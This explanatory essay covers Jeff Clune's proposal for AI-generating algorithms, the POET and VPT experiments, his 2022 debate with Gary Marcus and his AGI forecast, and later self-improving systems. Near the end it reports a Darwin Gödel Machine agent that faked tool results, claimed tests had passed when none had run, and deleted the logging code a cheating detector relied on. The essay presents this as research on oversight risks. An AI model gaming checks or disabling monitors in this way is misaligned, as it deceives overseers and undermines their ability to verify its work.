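# Jeff Clune's AI-generating algorithms and the dispute over hand-built general AI

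## What Clune proposed in 2019

General AI (AGI) means AI that is about as capable as people across most tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or labels photographs. Most researchers who want to build it work with neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, loosely analogous to neurons, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. The network's architecture is how many layers it has, which units connect to which, and what each unit computes. The learning algorithm is the rule that changes the weights based on data or reward. This is usually gradient descent, which shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error. In 2019, people still chose the architecture and learning algorithm for nearly every network, along with the data or simulated world it learned from.

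The computer scientist Jeff Clune thought that machines might eventually make all of these choices better. According to his website, he was then a senior research manager at Uber AI Labs, which he had helped to found, and an associate professor at the University of Wyoming. He had started out in philosophy, but told Uber in an interview that it frustrated him because philosophers do not get to test and improve their ideas. According to *Jeff Clune*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, his earlier work involved evolving neural networks, and he also simulated evolution on computers to study open questions in biology.

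### The manual approach

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) wrote that almost the whole field was following an unstated plan, which he called the "manual AI approach". In the first of its two phases, researchers discover the parts that intelligence might require, usually one per paper. Clune listed nearly sixty candidates and called the list very partial. It includes convolution (a wiring pattern that helps a network recognise an object wherever it appears in an image), attention, memory modules, planning algorithms and theory of mind. In the second phase, someone has to join all the parts into one thinking machine.

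Clune called this second job Herculean and complained that people rarely mention it. Parts interact, so one that works well with some parts may fail with others, and an engineer debugging a machine with a hundred opaque learned parts would struggle to tell which one caused a fault. The notable combinations up to then had joined around six to thirteen parts. Academic incentives add to the difficulty, because they favour small teams that publish a few papers a year, while the assembly might need an effort like the Apollo programme.

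Clune's definition of the manual approach includes work on convolution, attention and better optimisers, so it covered most deep learning researchers in 2019. The category is much wider than the programme of Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later debated Clune and who thinks that learning systems need built-in symbolic structure. It can include researchers who reject everything Marcus proposes. Clune also described a "mimic path", which copies the brain in as much detail as possible. He thought it was unlikely to be the fastest path because it gives up the efficiency that comes from abstraction.

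### The three pillars

Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts simple and learns by itself to produce general AI. He wanted to automate three parts of the process, which he called pillars: the architecture, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the learning happens. He later spoke of a fourth pillar.

Architecture search was the best studied of these. A program proposes many network designs, trains and scores each one, and keeps the best. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) recounts how Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used such a search in 2018 to find an image-recognition network that beat the best human designs. That search rearranged components that people had already invented. In 2020 Real's team tried a harder version, AutoML Zero, which started with only basic mathematical operations. It produced a neural network, and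 it found gradient descent in the same six lines of code a person would write, but none of its architectures rivalled human designs.

The second pillar, meta-learning, puts one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, a network learns a single task. The outer loop runs over many tasks, measuring how well the inner learner did and changing something about it so that it does better on the next task. One well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), changes the network's starting weights, θ. On task i, the inner loop takes a gradient step or two from θ and reaches new weights θᵢ. The outer loop computes the error of each θᵢ on test data from its task, adds up the errors, and adjusts θ by gradient descent to reduce the total. After many rounds, θ may not be good at any of the tasks, but a gradient step or two on any one of them produces weights that are good at it.

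Another family of methods automates more of the learning process. The outer loop sets the weights of a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, and then holds them fixed while the network works on a new task. The network can store what it learns about that task only in its activity, so the outer loop must find weights that make the activity behave like a learning algorithm. Clune liked the comparison with evolution, a slow and wasteful outer loop that produced animal brains able to learn from few examples. He used it to answer the objection that learning everything from scratch takes absurd amounts of data, arguing that the outer loop is wasteful but the finished learner need not be. The demonstrations were still small. In 2020 he and his colleagues reported a meta-learned network that handled 600 tasks in a row, a test of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network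 overwrites old skills as it acquires new ones.

But meta-learning needs a supply of tasks, and researchers who no longer design learning algorithms end up designing those tasks instead. Under Clune's third pillar, the system should generate its own environments, including the reward that defines success in each, and present them in a useful order. He considered this pillar the hardest and the least explored. Self-play, the method behind the champion Go programs, does this in a limited way, since the environment gets harder as the opponent improves. But the game stays the same, so playing Go will never produce a system that can drive or write poetry.

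What Clune calls the target-task approach rewards the generator for environments that bring learners closer to a chosen goal. This works for modest goals. His group trained a network to generate practice images for a second network, which learned to read handwritten digits from them four times faster than from real ones, although the generated images were unrecognisable to people. He expected the approach to fail for general AI, because there is no agreed measure of intelligence and even a good one would give a search no guidance at the start. He cites Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's example of breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. A measure can also mislead. Engineers rewarded for heating food ever faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

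Clune preferred an open-ended algorithm, a search process meant to keep producing new and interesting results without a fixed final goal. Environments and the agents that solve them would multiply together, as niches and species have on Earth. He expected general AI to emerge eventually as one of the solutions.

### POET, a small working example

A few months before the essay, Clune and colleagues at Uber published a first attempt at the third pillar, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019). They tested it on a two-legged cartoon robot crossing an obstacle course. A run begins with one flat course and one walker, a small neural network with random weights. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score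 of at least 230.

Each walker practises on its own course. The program makes 512 copies of the walker's weights θ, adds a different random disturbance εᵢ to each, records every copy's score E, and moves θ towards the disturbances that scored well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the disturbances and α is the step size. Once a walker scores 200, POET may copy its course and randomly change the gap width, stump height, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. It discards new courses on which the current walkers score below 50, because they are too hard to learn from, or above 300, because they are too easy. POET keeps up to twenty courses active at once and removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

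POET also periodically tests the walkers on one another's courses. If a walker from another course beats the current one, a copy of it replaces the current one. About half of the roughly 19,000 such tests in each run led to a replacement. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees, which worked well enough there. At iteration 400, POET created a new course with small stumps from the flat one. The shuffling walker kept stumbling on the new course, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training.

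The team then checked whether ordinary training could match these results. They took courses that POET had created and solved, and used the same method to train new walkers directly on each one, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below 230. The walkers had learned to edge forward and freeze before a serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. The team also tried training walkers on a curriculum, a sequence of courses that rose in small steps from flat ground to the target. This often worked on the easiest of three classes of course but fell short on the harder two. POET itself solved no course in the hardest class when the team switched off transfers.

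That last result is the most informative, because the other comparisons favor POET. The test courses were ones that POET had already solved. Nobody tested it on a course that someone else had chosen, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching a target set in advance. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET used along the line of courses that led to the target, which excludes POET's training on other branches.

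POET is far from being an AI-GA. People chose the walker's body, its network (two hidden layers of forty units), the training method and the few numbers used to describe a course. Those numbers have maximum values, so the courses eventually stop getting harder. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation. Clune wrote that nobody had yet attempted a system with all three pillars.

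### The first premise: learned parts replace hand-made ones

The first of Clune's two main premises for the approach is that, historically, learned systems have replaced hand-designed ones. In computer vision, researchers began by programming whole systems. They then designed feature detectors by hand, such as HOG and SIFT, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything from the image, with better results. Clune saw the same sequence in speech and translation and the start of it in architecture design, and he expected it to spread to the other components of machine learning. In support, he cited Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, who had argued that spring in *The Bitter Lesson* that building human ideas about thinking into machines fails in the long run. Chess gives the claim some support. Nielsen points out that Deep Blue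 combined massive search with expert knowledge of the game, whereas AlphaZero, two decades later, started from the rules and taught itself.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, and his answer applies to Clune as well. He objected that the human work had moved elsewhere. People designed convolution so that networks would not have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. People still choose the architecture and training regime, and they assemble and label the data. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave out this work. Sutton's essay supports Brooks on one detail, since Sutton acknowledges there that modern vision networks use convolution, the first item on Clune's list of hand-made parts.

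Clune can accept most of this. The places where Brooks finds people still at work are nearly the same as the three pillars. They disagree about the cost of automating them. Brooks thought that the computing bill was already beyond individuals and even large university departments, and that progress in chips was slowing, while Clune was counting on years or decades of exponential growth. The history is less conclusive here than Clune suggests. Learned features beat hand-made ones once data and computing power had grown enough. But architecture search had only some wins by 2019, mostly with human-made components, and generated environments had hardly any record to extrapolate from. Clune expected manual methods to produce better systems in the near to middle term, as HOG and SIFT had before 2012.

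### The second premise: evolution has already done it

Darwinian evolution is a simple process that produced the human mind. "We know it can work," Clune told Heaven about copying that process. In the 2019 paper, he wrote that learning as much as possible is the only approach certain to be able to succeed.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already found a gap in arguments of this kind. Any species that looks into its origins will find that evolution produced it, whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Human existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not, by itself, how much luck it took. But Shulman and Bostrom thought this objection could lose some or all of its force, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

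Even if evolution needed no special luck, rerunning it would take a great deal of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that all the animals alive at one time have about 10^25 neurons in total. Simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending largely on how detailed the simulated neurons must be. The fastest computer in 2012 could perform 10^16, and Shulman and Bostrom judged that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

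Later estimates fall within the 2012 range, which runs from about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations when converted from a rate to a total. A forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses what she calls an evolution anchor, which Epoch AI defines as the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Cotra put it at about 10^41 operations, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* recalculates it, giving an upper bound of 2 × 10^40.

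Clune concedes that evolution used an "unfathomable" amount of computation, but argues that researchers can save many orders of magnitude by working out which ingredients mattered instead of repeating the whole process. Shulman and Bostrom give some reasons to believe him. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, much of it went into traits such as immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid all that. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range that runs from hopeless to easily feasible. Evolution shows that an AI-GA can exist, given a planet and a billion years or more, but Clune acknowledged that it was an open question whether one could run on any computer people would own soon.

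### Environments, and the handwork that remains

Evolution also had a ready-made physical world to work in. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, thought the agenda was a natural one to pursue but suspected that the complexity of the real world had been crucial and would be very hard to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom, however, thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might work more efficiently than a copy of nature.

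One can take Shah's worry further. A generator that keeps producing environments worth learning from has to identify what is interesting, what a given learner is ready for and what will be useful later. Doing all this may already require general intelligence, in which case the third pillar presupposes the general intelligence it is meant to produce.

Clune bet that general principles for making good environments would be easier to find than a full curriculum would be to write by hand. This comparison with the manual approach does not fully answer the objection, but the principle he proposed comes closer. He suggested keeping an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn in it. A program can check both conditions from scores alone, and POET's cut-offs at 50 and 300 are a crude version of the second. Those cut-offs worked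 in POET, where every course consisted of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. A generator free to produce anything could make endless environments that are learnable but pointless. One major open question Clune listed was how to limit the generator to environments that people find interesting or that bear on real problems. He suggested, among other things, giving it access to the internet, with its textbooks, videos and existing benchmarks. He admitted that he did not know what the generator's reward should be, and that probably none of his ideas would simply work.

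An AI-GA also needs some hand-made parts. Clune's examples include particular kinds of artificial neuron, populations of agents, separate niches and an explicit rule for moving agents between them. He hypothesised that an AI-GA would need fewer such parts than the manual approach, and that people would therefore find and combine them sooner. He argued that if the manual approach succeeded with only a few simple principles, this would vindicate AI-GAs, because a system that learns everything from a few principles is closer to an AI-GA than to the manual approach. This argument is a little too convenient, because if the success of a human-designed system with few parts and a great deal of learning counts in favour of AI-GAs, then the two approaches differ by degree, and the forecast of which comes first depends partly on how one separates them. Clune himself said that hybrids would be hard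 to classify.

### How much he claimed

In the abstract, Clune calls the two approaches "roughly equally promising". Later in the paper he says that an AI-GA is more likely to produce general AI first, but that he is highly uncertain about this and either approach could win. He put the most emphasis on the division of effort. Tens of thousands of researchers were following the manual approach and very few were working on his. He argued that if an AI-GA had even a 1% to 5% chance of coming first, the approach should receive a corresponding share of resources.

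A reader who doubts both premises can still accept that argument, since they might think evolution would take too much computation and still grant the 1%. The argument assumes that general AI is worth having sooner, which Clune believed on balance, though he warned that his route was more dangerous than the manual one. He wanted people to pursue both routes even after one had succeeded, because growing an intelligence from simple beginnings would help explain how minds arise, and building one piece by piece would help explain how they work.

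## The December 2022 AGI Debate and the forecast for 2030

Clune made his case again on 23 December 2022 at the AGI Debate, an online event held about three weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Gary Marcus moderated the event and organised it with Vincent Boucher, the president of Montreal.AI. Montreal.AI's programme, *AI DEBATE 3*, lists sixteen speakers on five panels, covering neuroscience, common sense, architecture, ethics and policy. They included the linguist Noam Chomsky and a member of the Canadian parliament. The event consisted of short talks with discussion in between, and Clune and Marcus did not formally debate each other.

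Marcus wrote afterwards in *An epic AI Debate* that two speakers, Clune and the deep learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, were notably more optimistic about current techniques than the rest, and that "sparks flew" when they said so. That count is weak evidence of opinion in the field, since one side of the argument had helped to organise the event. Marcus also noted that no speaker, including Clune, thought AI in 2022 was anything like AGI.

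### The fourth pillar

Most of Clune's talk repeated the 2019 argument, including the appeal to evolution. But he added a fourth pillar, "leveraging human data", to the original three of learned architectures, learned learning algorithms and generated environments, according to VentureBeat's *What we learned about AI and deep learning in 2022*. The addition was recent, as the page for his podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (2022), still listed three pillars on 5 December.

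His example was a project he had worked on at OpenAI, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted a neural network to play the video game Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, does badly here because random behaviour almost never earns one. Collecting a single wooden log means holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. A program that chose at random whether to attack at each step would manage this about once in 2⁶⁰ (roughly 10¹⁸) attempts. Making a diamond pickaxe, the team's eventual target, takes a skilled player more than twenty minutes and about 24,000 actions.

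The web has a lot of video of people doing all this. A language model such as GPT can learn from web text by predicting the next word, because the correct word is in the text. But a video of someone playing Minecraft shows what happened on the screen, not which keys the player pressed. The team worked around the missing key presses in three steps.

1. They paid people to play and recorded their keys and mouse movements, which gave them 1,962 hours of video with known actions. With this they trained a network to look at the frames before and after a given moment and infer the action in the middle. This is fairly easy, because if the character leaves the ground in the next frame, the player must have pressed jump. The network identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly on recordings it had not seen.
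2. They ran this network over about 70,000 hours of online video, so that every frame now had a probable action attached to it.
3. They trained a second network to predict each action from the earlier frames alone, since a player cannot see the future.

In the third step, training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

Σₜ −log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here o₁ to oₜ are the frames up to time t, aₜ is the action the first network inferred, and π_θ is the probability the second network gives that action. GPT's training has the same form, with words in place of frames and actions.

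After this training, the network could chop down trees and make crafting tables, though it made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then trained it further on videos of people starting new games, and after that used reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. In ten-minute games, the network then made the diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time, while people with the same goal did so 12% of the time. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, more than 80% of the time, compared with 57% for people. When Baker and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on a network with random weights, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

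That last comparison is strong evidence for the fourth pillar. VPT also required little human labour. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recorded play, costing around $2,000, would have been enough for the first step. But VPT does not support the other three pillars, because people chose the network, the learning algorithm and the game, and wrote the list of rewards by hand. By Clune's 2019 definitions, it is closer to the manual approach than to an AI-GA.

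### How much the addition changes

The 2019 proposal included some human data, since Clune suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet, but an AI-GA was still supposed to start simple. Clune (2020), in *Invited Talk*, called the approach "an all-in bet on meta-learning", and a system that begins with eight years of recorded human play is a different bet. Evolution had no people to imitate, so it is evidence that the slow version of an AI-GA, without imitation, can work. A forecast for 2030 depends on the fast version, and we can't infer from evolution how much time imitation would save.

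Clune has described the fourth pillar in two ways. In March 2023 he told TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, that it was an "optional speed up". He said one could build an AI-GA without human data, but it would probably take a long time, and the resulting intelligence might look much less like ours. But in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he listed VPT-style pre-training among the likely "essential ingredients" of AI-GAs. The two statements are compatible if he meant that human data is optional in principle but essential for building an AI-GA soon.

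He also explained on TalkRL how the original three pillars would still be useful. Training on human data alone is unlikely to produce a cure for cancer, because no human knows one. A system would have to choose experiments, run them and learn from the results, and generated tasks and meta-learning would help it do that. Architecture search would have to work mostly through small trials, because nobody can afford a full GPT training run for every candidate design. "GPT alone will not be enough", he said, but GPT inside an AI-GA might bring success decades earlier.

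The revision is sensible, but it makes the proposal harder to test. In 2019, a large human-designed network that became AGI by learning from human text would have been a win for the manual approach. After 2022, Clune could credit part of that result to the fourth pillar. Unlike people who simply build larger language models, he still claims that the other three pillars are necessary, or at least would lead to AGI much faster.

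### What Marcus thought was missing

Marcus set out the opposing case at length in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). His goal was "robust" AI, which can apply what it knows reliably in new situations, as an ordinary adult can. He considered this a more modest goal than AGI, but thought neural networks alone would not reach it.

Marcus gives the example of a simple network trained on pairs of binary numbers in which the output is the same as the input, so 0010 gives 0010, 1000 gives 1000, and 1010 gives 1010. A person soon sees that the rule is to copy the number. The network appears to have learned the same rule, since it gets new cases such as 1100 right, but given 1111, it typically answers 1110. All the training numbers were even, so their last digit was always 0, and the network learned to output 0 in that position. Each output unit has its own weights, so what the network learned about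 copying the other three digits does not carry over to the fourth. Marcus reported that adding layers or making them larger made no difference.

An ordinary computer program doesn't have this problem. If a programmer writes y = x, where x is a variable that can stand for any number, the rule holds even for numbers the program has never processed. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation, which consists of variables, their possible values, a way of binding a value to a variable, and operations that work on whatever value is bound. He thinks people do something similar from early in life. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta" could recognise the same pattern in new syllables.

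Symbols do not learn by themselves, so Marcus proposed neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. He wanted such a system to have a large stock of abstract and causal knowledge, a way of reasoning with it, and "cognitive models", or internal records of the things in a situation, their properties and their relations. An error by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, illustrates why he thought these records mattered. When GPT-2 was told that six frogs were on a log, that two left and that three joined, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. It correctly answered with a number but had not kept track of the frogs. A system with a record of the scene would subtract two and add three to get seven.

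Marcus accepted that more data and larger networks had some value, but he did not expect them to solve this problem. He thought networks mainly memorise their training examples and fill in the space between them. More examples make that space bigger, but everyday life keeps producing cases outside it. He made the same point against Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. The successes Sutton cited for general methods came from closed domains such as board games and speech recognition, whereas common sense has to deal with situations that nobody listed in advance. His example was Apollo 13, when air filters had to be improvised while the crew was running out of air.

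At the debate, Marcus said that current approaches had not solved reasoning, abstraction, factuality, or compositionality, which means working out the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. Other speakers also preferred hybrids. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, described a system in which language models propose hypotheses and a separate reasoning component checks them, and Artur d'Avila Garcez argued directly for neurosymbolic methods.

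The copying example gives Marcus's argument only limited support because it concerns one simple kind of network, and he acknowledged that results depend heavily on how the problem is set up. GPT models use a different architecture, the transformer, which applies the same weights at every position in a text, so they do not have the same fault in the same form. The frog example is more relevant, but it shows only that GPT-2 could not keep track of a scene. Experiments would have to show whether a much larger network of the same type could. Marcus called symbolic operations the only known solution, so there could be others that nobody had found yet.

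Marcus's examples of successful hybrids are better evidence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined neural networks with an explicit search tree, and he pointed out that the networks alone played worse. But Sutton could also cite AlphaGo, because the general methods he recommended were search and learning.

If Marcus is right that people are born with some machinery for handling symbols, evolution must have put it there, and evolution is Clune's model of an outer loop. Innate structure in people is therefore compatible with an AI-GA that finds the same structure by search. Marcus told Schmidhuber during the event that he agreed with him about meta-learning in principle, if not in the details. He and Clune disagree about whether engineers have to supply the symbolic machinery, and whether anyone should expect a search to find it soon.

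### The argument about "the same playbook"

Clune argued for scale by asking the other speakers whether they agreed that ChatGPT had fewer of the flaws under discussion than GPT-3, and GPT-3 fewer than GPT-2 and GPT-1. If so, he argued, "the same playbook, just scaled up" had removed those flaws, and he asked why the field should stop there and add more structure. Tiernan Ray reported the exchange for ZDNET, and *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, reproduces it.

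Dileep George, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, agreed that the systems were improving but not that they had fewer flaws. He said that many algorithms improve with scale, so what matters is how efficiently they do it. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who studies common sense in AI, disputed the role of scale. She said that ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest GPT-3 model but was "better trained through a huge amount of human feedback", meaning that people had judged or corrected the model's answers and OpenAI had trained it on the results. She mentioned rumours that OpenAI had spent more than $10 million on this, and suggested that it might be a case of "more manual data". She also disagreed that ChatGPT was better.

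Clune's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats GPT-3's mistakes as permanent limits. Marcus's own GPT-2 examples were only about three years old, and critics who had expected particular errors to persist had reason to be less sure of the next set. But Clune extrapolated from four models without measuring how many flaws remained or how fast they were disappearing. A steady fall in errors is also consistent with Choi's main worry that nobody knew how many unusual cases were left.

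Choi was right about the last of the three steps. If ChatGPT was no larger than GPT-3, scale cannot explain the difference between them. Her reply does not address the two earlier steps, in which OpenAI did mostly train larger networks on more text. She said herself that the $10 million was a rumour, but her point does not depend on the amount.

It is less clear that her reply helps Marcus. Human feedback is a form of data, and OpenAI used it to adjust the weights of the same kind of network, without having to add variables, rules or a separate reasoning component. If feedback produced the gains, then people's judgements are valuable training material, which fits Clune's fourth pillar rather well. But his larger ambition is an algorithm that produces general AI by itself, and such an algorithm should not need thousands of hours of paid correction. Clune also did not think the method he was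 defending was sufficient, as his remarks about GPT three months later show.

### Thirty per cent by 2030

Clune ended his talk by forecasting a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, defining AGI as AI "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work". In the passage New Savanna reproduces, he said AGI could be reached "within the current paradigm". VentureBeat adds the qualification that current deep learning would be enough "with some key enhancements". He also said society needed to start planning immediately. Marcus responded, "I'll take your bet."

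The definition doesn't specify whether to count work by tasks, hours or wages, whether to include physical jobs, or whether "by 2030" means the beginning or the end of the year. AI could also be capable of work long before it does that work, since companies can take years to adopt a technology that already works. When TalkRL asked Clune about the forecast in March 2023, he said he would stick with it, though he might be "a little bit more aggressive now". This time he spoke of AI doing half of the work that people were paid for in 2023. Fixing the year is an improvement, because otherwise the work being measured changes as people leave automated jobs for new ones. But the change from "capable of doing" to "doing" makes the test harder to pass. In the same answer he said that AI would "probably" meet this definition by around 2030, which sounds like a probability above 30%.

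There is no sign that Marcus's offer became a formal bet. Ray's report gives no stakes, odds, deadline or judge, and Marcus's own account of the evening mentions Clune's forecast but no wager. By contrast, Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI with specific tests earlier that year. Fortune (2022) reported that other people's contributions had raised the pool to $500,000, that the writer Kevin Kelly had offered to host the bet, and that Musk had not replied.

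Odds matter here because Clune thought AGI by 2030 was unlikely. By his own estimate, he would have expected to lose money betting on it at even odds. At odds matching his 30% estimate, he would stake $30 against Marcus's $70 and expect to break even, since 0.3 × $70 − 0.7 × $30 = 0. Marcus gave no probability at the event, but if his was 5%, he would expect to gain 0.95 × $30 − 0.05 × $70 = $25. Clune would have no financial reason to accept these terms, but both men would expect to profit at any odds between their two estimates. For example, if Clune staked $17.50 against $82.50, each would expect to gain $12.50.

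One can also score the forecasts without money by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if AGI arrives and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| | AGI by 2030 | No AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's result if he stakes $70 against $30 | loses $70 | gains $30 |
| Squared error of Clune's 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Squared error of an assumed 5% for Marcus | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

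Marcus would have the better score by only 0.0875 if AGI failed to arrive, whereas Clune would have the better score by 0.4125 if it did. The arrival of AGI would also be stronger evidence about which forecast was better. It would favour Clune's 30% forecast over a 5% forecast by a factor of six. The absence of AGI would favour the 5% forecast by a factor of only about 1.4, because that forecast gives the outcome a probability of 95% and Clune gave it 70%.

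## Results from 2023 to 2026 that bear on the dispute

Much of Clune's work since the debate starts from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad, mostly human-made data. In effect, this puts his fourth pillar, the use of human data, first. A search algorithm then looks for improvements to the software around the model or to the things the model builds.

Three of these projects match the original pillars fairly well. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2025) is a form of architecture search that designs agents instead of networks. An agent here is a language model plus the program that gives it instructions and tools. A fixed "meta-agent" writes new agents and tests them on a benchmark. *OMNI-EPIC* (2025) belongs to the third pillar. It uses foundation models to program new environments and judge which ones people would find interesting, a problem Clune had left open in 2019.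 *Hyperagents* (2026) is closest to the second pillar because, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the system can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" was a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. Such a proof is almost never possible for a complicated AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Clune was one of the paper's two senior authors, and the team presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

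The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Python program that passes it tasks, and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views and edits files. The agent can rewrite the Python program and the tools, but the model's weights stay fixed. Each of the 80 rounds has three steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
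2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes one new feature, and adds it to its code to make a new agent.
3. The system tries the new agent on ten tasks and discards it if it can no longer edit code. Promising agents get more tasks, up to 200.

Rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself.

The team used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents change existing Python projects to follow an instruction, and in Polyglot they mostly write short programs from scratch in several languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, where OpenAI's o3-mini replaced Claude for the test tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the improvements were mundane. Later agents could replace one passage in a file without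 overwriting the rest, and they made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
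| Archive, but always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive is easy to beat because it cannot go back after a bad change, so the version that always picks the highest scorer is a fairer test of open-ended search. The full system beat that second version by about ten points on SWE-bench and by four tasks out of fifty on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, two of the winning agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, and a search that always picked the highest scorer would probably have abandoned them.

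Only the last row bears on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that makes the next AI better. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points, a real contribution but less than half of the total gain.

The improvements also transferred unevenly to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent scored 36.8% with the same model, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent, so much of what the search found on Polyglot was probably specific to o3-mini.

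A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The resulting agent was comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source agents. The system could not change its rules for choosing parent agents or retrain its language model. It also assumes that an agent's benchmark score indicates how well the agent can improve itself. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to relax this assumption by judging an agent together with its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

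In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one agent cheated. The model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call, including the results, instead of using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 2 and used a detector that checked the model's own text for certain markers. The agent's program recorded these markers whenever a tool really ran, so finding them in the model's text meant that it was imitating a tool call.

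One agent, from a line that had tried removing imaginary tool calls from the output, scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by disobeying its instructions and deleting the code that recorded the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. The team had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and saw more cheating when they left it visible. This is a small example of the risk Clune sees in systems that improve themselves.

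### The AI Scientist

Most research questions, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's task, do not come with a score to improve. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that Clune co-wrote, describes The AI Scientist, a system that handles research from choosing a question to writing the paper. Language models propose ideas and discard those too close to published work. They then write and run experiments as a branching search, repairing code that fails and building on the results that look best. The system starts with a working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and then removes components to see which ones mattered. Finally, it writes a paper, and another program reviews it.

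The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, having planned to withdraw any AI-written paper.

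This showed that a machine could produce a paper that passed blind review with no human edits to its ideas, code or text, but not that it could do so reliably. The team had selected the three papers from a larger number by picking the most promising outputs at each stage. The workshop also sought negative results, which the successful paper reported, and it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three typical workshop submissions would have had about two acceptances on average, and one or none about 22% of the time, so one success in three is weak evidence of whether the system was better or worse than a typical author. The team's own reviewers judged none of the papers good enough for the main conference.

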